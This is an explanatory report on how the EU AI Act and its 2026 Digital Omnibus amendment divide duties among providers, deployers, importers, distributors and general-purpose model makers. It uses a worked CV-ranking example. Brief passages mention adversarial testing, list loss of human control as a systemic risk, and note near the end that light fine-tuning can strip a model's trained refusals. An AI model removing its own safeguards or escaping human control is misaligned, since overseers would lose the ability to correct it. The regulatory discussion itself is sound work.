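# How the EU AI Act Allocates Duties Along the AI Value Chain

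## Who counts as a provider, deployer, importer or distributor, and what must each do?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it for the first time, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some duties and rewrote others.

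An AI product usually passes through several organisations, which together form the AI value chain. For example, one company trains a model, another builds software on it, other firms import and resell the software, and a bank or an employer uses it. The Act gives these organisations different duties. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if someone in the EU uses the output of their systems.

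### Duties that follow the role

EU legislators modelled much of the Act on product-safety law, which requires the CE marking on products such as toys and electrical goods. Under that law, the manufacturer tests the product, collects the evidence in a technical file and affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets EU rules. The importer checks that the manufacturer did all this, and the wholesaler or shop checks what it can see.

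An EU decision of 2008 provides the general template for these duties. CECheck's *Importer obligations* explains that, under this decision, an importer must verify that the manufacturer carried out the right assessment, drew up technical documentation and affixed the marking. Importers of high-risk AI have nearly the same duties. Distributors face a lighter standard. According to CECheck's *Distributor obligations*, they must act with due care and verify visible features. Product law also treats an importer that sells a product under its own brand as the manufacturer. The Luxembourg government explains this rule for accessible products, and Article 25 of the AI Act contains an equivalent.

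The template places duties on those who make and sell a product, but the AI Act also regulates deployers, the organisations that use one.

Duties attach to roles, so a company has to work out its role separately for each system, and it may hold more than one at once. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points out that a deployer can also be a provider. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it under its own name is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

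The product model also explains why the Act relies so heavily on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers design, test and document a high-risk system against that purpose. Software sold for sorting invoices does not become high-risk just because a customer could use it for hiring. If a customer does use it for hiring, Article 25 may make that customer the provider.

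### Models, systems and levels of risk

The Act separates models from systems. An AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. For example, the chatbot that people open in a browser is a system built on a language model. Makers of general-purpose models have their own duties. The roles of deployer, importer and distributor apply only to systems.

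Lawyers usually sort the rules into four tiers, as WilmerHale's *Obligations for Deployers, Providers, Importers and Distributors of High-Risk AI Systems* (2024) does. The top tier covers practices that Article 5 forbids, such as scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which carry extensive requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties only, and the fourth covers everything else.

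A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1) or Article 6(2) of the Act. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product regulated by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers systems with a use listed in Annex III. Those uses include employment, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations* gives CV screening tools as an example.

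The Omnibus narrowed the product route. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, contains a new rule that software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety functions is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Legislators also moved machinery to a list of products to which the Act's high-risk duties do not directly apply.

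A provider may exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal data almost certainly profiles them.

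### The four roles

Article 3 defines the roles, and the Omnibus left those definitions alone.

A **provider** develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service under that name also counts, and it makes no difference whether anyone pays. A company that commissions an AI system from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider.

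A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

An **importer** is a person or company in the EU that places on the EU market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU. The legal definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, puts importers inside the EU, although WilmerHale locates them outside it. Their location matters because it gives authorities a company within their reach.

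A **distributor** is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market. The importer is the one who places the system on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Later supplies only make the system available.

Most of what these four owe concerns high-risk systems.

| Role | Before sale or use | Records | Reports | When something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
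| Provider (Articles 9–21, 43, 47–49, 72, 73) | Meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. Run a quality management system. Complete the conformity assessment, declare conformity, affix the CE marking and register where required. | Technical documentation and declaration for 10 years; logs under its control for at least six months | Monitor the system after sale; report risks and serious incidents to authorities | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform the rest of the chain |
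| Importer (Article 23) | Verify the conformity assessment, technical documentation, CE marking, declaration, instructions and the provider's EU representative. Add its own name and address. | Declaration, instructions and any certificate for 10 years | Tell the provider, its representative and authorities if the system presents a risk | Keep the system off the market until it conforms |
| Distributor (Article 24) | Verify the CE marking, declaration and instructions, the contact details of provider and importer, and the provider's quality management system. | No fixed period; must document its own checks for authorities on request | Tell the provider or importer of a risk; tell authorities too if it has already supplied the system | Hold the system back; if already supplied, correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that another company does |
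| Deployer (Articles 26, 27) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and check the input data it controls. Inform workers and affected people. Some must assess the impact on fundamental rights. | Logs under its control for at least six months | Report risks to the provider or distributor and the authority; report serious incidents to the provider first, then to the others | Suspend use if following the instructions may still create a risk |

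Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 9 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life, covering both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This duty extends only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Article 10 requires training and testing data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 14 requires a design that lets a human overseer understand, override and stop the system, and that keeps the overseer alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

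The assurance a CE marking gives depends on who did the conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does it alone, by internal control, so the marking on a hiring tool is the provider's own declaration. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards or specifications. AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the relevant product law. Importers and distributors must verify that the paperwork exists, but their listed duties do not include testing whether a hiring tool ranks people fairly.

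Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies and private firms that provide public services when they use most systems on the Annex III list. It also applies to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, which in practice includes banks and insurers, as the German engineering association VDE notes. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

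### A CV-ranking tool from the United States

Suppose an American company develops software that ranks job applications. A Dutch firm imports it, a Polish firm resells it, and a Spanish retailer uses it to choose whom to interview. Suppose also that the high-risk rules already apply.

The American developer is the provider, even though it has no office in the EU. It must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. If other data is not enough for this, Article 4a permits it to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, under strict safeguards. It must test the tool against metrics set in advance and state the expected accuracy in the instructions, along with performance for particular groups when appropriate. It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the developer's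 compliance documents available to authorities. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and inform the relevant authority.

The Dutch importer checks the documents, adds its name and address, and keeps its copies for ten years. If the developer never appointed a representative, the importer cannot put the tool on the market. The Polish distributor has less to check, and whether it must hold the tool back depends on the information it already has. If it sold the tool under its own brand, it would normally become the provider and take on much heavier duties.

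The retailer, which deals most directly with the applicants, must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to disregard a ranking. If it uploads profiles of past employees for comparison, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it uses the tool on its own workers, for instance in internal promotions, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists these duties in full. Unlike a public hospital using the same tool, a private retailer ordinarily does not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment.

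Suppose the retailer notices that the tool keeps ranking women with career breaks at the bottom. If it has reason to think that the tool endangers fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay. This may also be a serious incident, which includes an AI failure that leads to a breach of EU fundamental-rights law. In that case, the retailer must immediately inform the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The developer must investigate, either fix or withdraw the tool, and warn the others.

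Who is answerable depends on which duty failed:

- The developer, if it neglected the bias in its data or skipped proper testing.
- The importer, if it missed a required check or sold the tool despite sufficient reason to doubt it.
- The distributor, if it ignored a missing document or a warning in its possession.
- The retailer, if it departed from the instructions, left nobody competent in charge or carried on after seeing the pattern.

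Several of them can be in breach at once. The developer's failure does not excuse the retailer, which must also follow other EU and national law, including the law on discrimination at work. A rejected applicant may complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists these rights in Articles 85 and 86. The Act gives the applicant no claim for compensation, so any such claim has to rest on other law.

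### What falls outside

Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is not a deployer, but if they use it for an employer, they are acting within a deployer's organisation. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited the use of AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on use binds deployers, so on its wording it does not cover a private individual who makes such an image for purely personal ends, though criminal law may still apply. The provider of the software has separate obligations under the ban.

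The Act also exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built and used solely for scientific research. It exempts free and open-source systems too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

Most other systems carry only light duties. Article 50 sets transparency rules, including requirements to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text. All providers and deployers must also take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, meaning the skills to use AI with an understanding of its risks. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could.

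### Fines, and the duties that do not yet apply

For most breaches of the duties attached to a role, Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading an authority, and €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and may provide for warnings as well as fines.

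As of December 2026, no company owes the high-risk duties in the table. The amending text, available as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), starts them on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explained that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Some connected provisions, such as those on conformity assessment and incident reports, formally apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, recorded in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. They have little practical effect while the classification rules in Article 6 are on hold.

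The prohibitions and the literacy duty have applied since February 2025, apart from the new ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The transparency rules took effect in August 2026, and providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

Many existing products will remain exempt under Article 111 even after the new dates. A high-risk system that reached the market before the high-risk duties began to apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. If the American developer starts selling its CV tool in the EU in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, neither the developer nor the retailer will have to meet the high-risk duties for it.

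## When does responsibility pass to another company, and what does the first one still owe?

The American developer of the CV-ranking tool starts out as its provider, but another company can take over that role, sometimes without meaning to. Article 25 of the Act governs the handover. The EU rewrote parts of the article in July 2026, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a page on the European Commission's help site, gives the new wording and marks the changes.

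### Three ways to become the provider

A distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system is still high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

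The company then owes everything that Article 16 requires of a provider.

Unlike the other two rules, the rule on rebranding allows for contracts that allocate the obligations differently. The Polish reseller could sell the CV tool under its own brand while the American developer agrees to keep doing the testing and paperwork. Article 25 does not settle whether such a contract binds an authority or only determines which company bears the cost.

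Article 25(3) has a separate rule for manufacturers of regulated products. Suppose a lift manufacturer buys AI software that serves as a high-risk safety component. The manufacturer becomes the software's provider if it sells the software with the lift under its own name, or if the software goes into service under that name after the lift is sold.

Machinery no longer falls under this rule, because the Omnibus moved it to the list of products outside most of the Act. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028, but the provisions it must carry over do not include Article 25. Makers of AI-equipped machines may therefore lack the claims on suppliers that lift manufacturers will have. For lifts and the other products still covered, the EU now allows limits on the duties in Articles 17 to 25 where product law already protects people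 equally well. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system has reached the market or entered use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy or human oversight, or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

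A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whoever makes it. If the original provider makes the change, it remains the provider and repeats the assessment, but a customer that makes the change becomes the provider and is responsible for the assessment. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, eases this somewhat by not requiring a company to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

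Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider determined in advance how the system and its performance may change, and recorded this in the technical documentation, those changes are not substantial modifications. A CV tool that adjusts its rankings based on recruiters' feedback could qualify if it stays within the limits the provider assessed.

Much therefore depends on what the provider wrote down at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. A broad first assessment requires more work from the provider but lets its customers make more changes without a new assessment. If the provider keeps the assessment narrow, that work, and possibly the provider role, moves to the customers.

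### A retailer changes its hiring tool

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records. The department also adds a feature that analyses video recordings from candidates and recommends who would suit the job.

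Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, the vendor never trained or validated the model on that kind of data, and the video feature is new. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor anticipated them. The retailer would then be the provider of the altered tool, even though it has an HR department rather than a team that knows how to test AI.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. Suppose the retailer adds no data or features but uses the tool for all its vacancies, from shelf-stackers to accountants. The use is still recruitment, and Schnurr finds the Act ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. But the definition of a substantial modification refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and this vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs. That favours treating the extension as substantial, especially since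 a tool that ranks shop assistants well may rank accountants badly.

In another variant, the retailer's HR department regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such shifts, this is probably routine maintenance. If the vendor never expected customers to retrain the model, the retailer has made an unforeseen change that may well affect compliance.

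The retailer might also use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or training data. The settings page is evidence that the vendor expected such adjustments, but not that it tested the settings the retailer chose.

Finally, the vendor may replace the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification again depends on the first assessment. Either way, the vendor remains the provider because it made the change, and it must carry out any new assessment.

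Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples, as EU authorities have done for software in medical devices. He also warns against a strict reading, because companies might stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. That concern is reasonable, but retraining that looks like an ordinary update can make a hiring tool less accurate for one group, which the requirements on data and accuracy are meant to catch.

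### General-purpose systems used for hiring

Nobody has assessed general-purpose systems for a particular high-risk purpose, so there is no baseline for comparison. The transfer of responsibility depends instead on whether someone has given the system a high-risk purpose.

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a CV filter on it. The filter sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has turned a system with no high-risk purpose into a recruitment tool, so it is clearly the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the underlying technology.

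The other case is far more common in offices. A company gives all its employees a general assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also have it compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees, but the staff still screen and rank candidates themselves. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. He sees the same problem at a university where teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark students' work by hand against those answers.

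Comparing candidates by skills and experience comes close to the evaluation of candidates listed in Annex III. But responsibility passes under Article 25 here only if the company has modified the system's intended purpose, and a few employees typing questions into a chatbot have not obviously done that. An instruction from management to compare all applicants this way would be better evidence of a new purpose. The exemption for preparatory tasks might cover plain summaries, but it is unlikely to cover a comparison of named applicants, which probably counts as profiling.

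The company's duties depend on whether it has changed the chatbot's purpose, and the Act has no intermediate position for this kind of use. If the purpose has changed, the company owes the full set of provider duties, even though it only subscribes to the chatbot. If it has not, there is no high-risk system, and the company does not owe even the lighter duties of a deployer, such as telling applicants about the AI. Schnurr objects that a low threshold for finding a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

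### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider in one of the three ways above, Article 25(2) releases the first provider from that role, but only for "that specific AI system". The American developer would remain the provider of every unmodified copy of its tool.

It also has to help its successor. The original Act already required close cooperation, the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. In June 2026 Schnurr complained that the extent of this was still undetermined. The amendment, adopted the following month, names three things that the first provider must supply where relevant:

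- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The second item may be the most useful to the retailer with the altered hiring tool. If the vendor knows that its model marks down applicants with employment gaps, it must now tell the retailer. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and intellectual property from this duty, so the companies can still argue over how much detail the documentation should contain.

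The first provider may also not know that its system has been modified. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell it, and a company that sells online access to a chat system to thousands of customers can hardly see what each of them builds. In practice, the first provider's help will probably begin only when the new provider asks for it.

The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Under the original wording, this provider did not have to hand over documentation, and the 2026 text adds that it need not cooperate either. The opt-out seems to apply only to the third way of becoming a provider, changing a system's purpose, because the other two involve systems that are already high-risk. So the vendor of the retailer's hiring tool could not use it, but the company behind the general chat system could.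 If it did, the maker of the CV filter would have all the provider's duties and no right to help under Article 25(2).

Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify how or where a company must state that it rules out high-risk use, or whether technical safeguards must back up the statement. The Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems give some indication of how clear the statement must be. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an exclusion in the terms of service is insufficient if the provider's marketing or examples promote the excluded use. The draft deals with classification rather than the opt-out, but it suggests that a company that advertises its chatbot to recruiters while its terms forbid recruitment could itself be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

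### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies whether or not the provider role has changed hands. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes used or integrated in it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered, which confirmed the view of Schnurr and others that "components" already included them.

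Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a volunteer who publishes a program for reading PDF files does not have to sign an agreement with every company that puts it in a hiring tool. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those that anyone may download. It is unclear how this should work, because the developer of such a model may never learn who its users are, let alone sign contracts with them. Free web services seldom qualify for the exemption, because few have an open-source licence.

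Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, reads the supplier's duty to share information as limited to what the provider needs for a specific obligation under the Act. He suggests that the more an input shapes the risks of the final system, the more information the provider should be able to request. He proposes that a trusted third party could check sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses, and report the result to the provider. Sending the material to an authority instead would be harder to reconcile with Article 25(4), which requires the supplier to help the provider.

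### Suppliers with no contract

The rule works best with two companies that already do business together, but often more are involved. A hiring firm may build its tool on one company's chat system, which runs on another company's model. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which is built on OpenAI's GPT. The hiring firm has a contract with the seller of the chat system but perhaps none with the maker of the model.

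Schnurr compares two ways of getting the information to the hiring firm. In the direct arrangement, the firm makes a separate agreement with each supplier, including the model maker. This is closer to the wording of Article 25(4), which refers only to agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. In the chain-based arrangement, the firm deals with the seller of the chat system, which collects the necessary information from the model maker and passes it on.

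The direct arrangement requires far more agreements than a chain. Suppose 50 hiring firms use the same chat system, which relies on four models and three outside sources of data. Under the direct arrangement, each firm would need eight agreements, one with the system's seller and one with each of the seven suppliers, for a total of 400. With a chain, each firm would make one agreement with the seller, and the seller would make seven with the suppliers, for a total of 57. The firms would also not have to identify the suppliers, which they may be unable to do.

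Schnurr recommends the chain and finds some support for it in Recital 88 of the Act's preamble, which refers to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into its system. Its weakness, he concedes, is that Article 25(4) barely covers relationships further up the chain. The seller of the chat system can pass on only what its own contracts entitle it to. Article 53 requires model makers to give some documentation to companies that build on their models, but no similar rule covers data suppliers.

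He goes further and proposes that a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the high-risk provider covering that system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms. Otherwise, he argues, rules for high-risk AI would come to apply to ordinary digital services whose owners don't know where their products end up, and some suppliers might refuse to serve fields such as medicine.

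The obvious objection is that this lets suppliers opt out of a duty that legislators made mandatory. Article 25(4) has no opt-out, although Article 25(2) does. The EU amended both paragraphs in July 2026, a month after Schnurr's paper, and added neither an opt-out nor a direct-contract condition to Article 25(4). His point about medicine can also be used against his position, because a supplier that forbids high-risk use in its terms has withdrawn from medicine too. And when a supplier avoids the duty, the hiring firm must still show that its tool is accurate and robust, but with less information about the component the tool depends on most.

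Schnurr partly addresses this by proposing that a disclaimer should not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and either markets its product for such uses or has knowingly accepted them. That would stop the crudest evasion, but it would not reach a model maker that sells only through intermediaries, because his proposal limits the duty under Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract.

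Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or gave input to the series in which both papers appeared. CERRE states that the members are not responsible for the contents, and the practical problems Schnurr describes are real. But Microsoft sells the kind of intermediate system in question and would benefit from a narrower duty.

### Fines and missing guidance

The original Act did not list breaches of Article 25 among those that carry the middle tier of fines under Article 99(4). The amendment added the obligations of "providers and operators" under Article 25(2) and (4) to that list. Once the duties apply, a first provider that withholds documentation, or a company that fails to make a supplier agreement, can be fined.

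The new provision may still miss some suppliers. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A firm that only supplies data or a software tool is none of these, so it is doubtful whether it can be fined. The high-risk provider it supplies certainly can be, so if the supplier refuses to sign an agreement, its customer could be fined instead.

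Article 25 takes effect with the other high-risk duties, from December 2027. Companies still lack much of the guidance they need before then. The Commission's list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes one set of guidelines on the value chain and another on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published neither. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model terms for supplier contracts, but in June Schnurr still described these as something it might develop.

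Technical standards, which could help settle what the "state of the art" requires of a supplier, are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

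## What do makers of general-purpose models owe to regulators and to those who build on them?

A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model can test the tool's rankings, but only the maker of the model knows what data went into it and what weaknesses turned up in testing. The Act therefore gives makers of general-purpose models their own duties in Articles 51 to 55, which already apply, unlike the high-risk duties.

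### Why models have their own rules

The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may run a CV filter, a homework tutor and a customer-service bot. If the Act covered only those finished products, the three firms that made them would be responsible for a model that none of them made. *Recital 101* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's website, explains that downstream providers need to understand a model to build it into their products and to meet their own legal obligations.

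It is hard to measure whether a model can do enough different tasks to count as general-purpose, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives the threshold as 10^23 operations for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the definition if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a versatile model below the threshold may qualify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

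### What every model maker owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
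- publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The copyright policy matters because EU law lets rights holders reserve their works from most commercial text and data mining, and the provider must detect and respect those reservations. The public summary gives authors and publishers some idea of whether a provider used their work.

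Authorities can get much more information than customers can. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the documents for authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum for customers.

| Subject | What authorities can request (Article 53 and Annex XI) | What downstream providers receive (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence | The same |
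| Integration | Tools and instructions needed to build the model into a system | The same, plus software versions, links with other software and hardware, and maximum input size |
| Training data | Type, origin and curation; also quantity, main characteristics, selection methods and methods for detecting bias | Type, origin and curation |
| Design and training | Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Not listed |
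| Computing power and energy | Operations used, training time, energy consumption | Not listed |
| Evaluation | Results; for models with systemic risk, also detailed methods and any adversarial testing | Not listed |

The model maker must supply the downstream information without waiting for a request, and keep both sets up to date.

Makers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and do not need an EU representative. To qualify, they must license the model so that anyone can use, change and distribute it, and publish the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. Under the guidelines, they also may not charge for the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a small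 open model can therefore examine the weights but has no right under Article 53 to learn more about where the training data came from than the public summary contains.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The definition does not settle whether harms that build up from many ordinary uses count.

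A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Or the Commission may designate it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of users.

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

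Compute is easy to count before a model is tested, but it is an imperfect guide to capability because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect such improvements. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the text in force after the July 2026 amendment.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this class.

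Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must track serious incidents and report them and possible fixes to the AI Office without undue delay. And it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

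### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves many details unspecified, including how often a provider must evaluate a model and what counts as undue delay. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

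The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory to it must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They write a safety framework that sets out in advance which level of risk they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The Code sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

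Some commitments concern a provider's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it harder for a provider to neglect safety while claiming that all its staff were responsible for it.

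By August 2025 the signatories of the code of practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act, but it has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

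A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that the signatory fell short. The European Union stated in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that comes with following an official European standard.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

Many companies adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission decides whether such a company counts as a model provider mainly by asking whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, under the Commission's guidelines, the company counts as a provider if its modification used more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

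Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the estimate above, the original training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. The firm uses 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. Training on them once takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, so the firm would need about five billion CVs to reach it.

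The firm may not know how much compute training the original model took, because Annex XII does not entitle it to that figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fallback threshold as one third of 10^25 if the original model has high-impact capabilities and one third of 10^23 if it does not. For the model in the example, which falls below 10^25, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 60 times lower than the real threshold. The CV firm would still be far below it, but a company that retrains a model on tens of billions of tokens could become a provider merely because the original maker did not disclose its compute figure.

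A company that becomes a model provider by modifying a model has provider duties only for its modification, so it has to document the changes and the new training data. The Commission expects few companies to qualify this way for now. The rule's weakness is that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, which may matter more for safety than a large amount of harmless retraining. Such fine-tuning could still meet the test of significant change, but a company that checks only the one-third figure would miss it.

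The separate rules on systems still apply, so the CV firm is the provider of a high-risk hiring system even though it is not the provider of the model.

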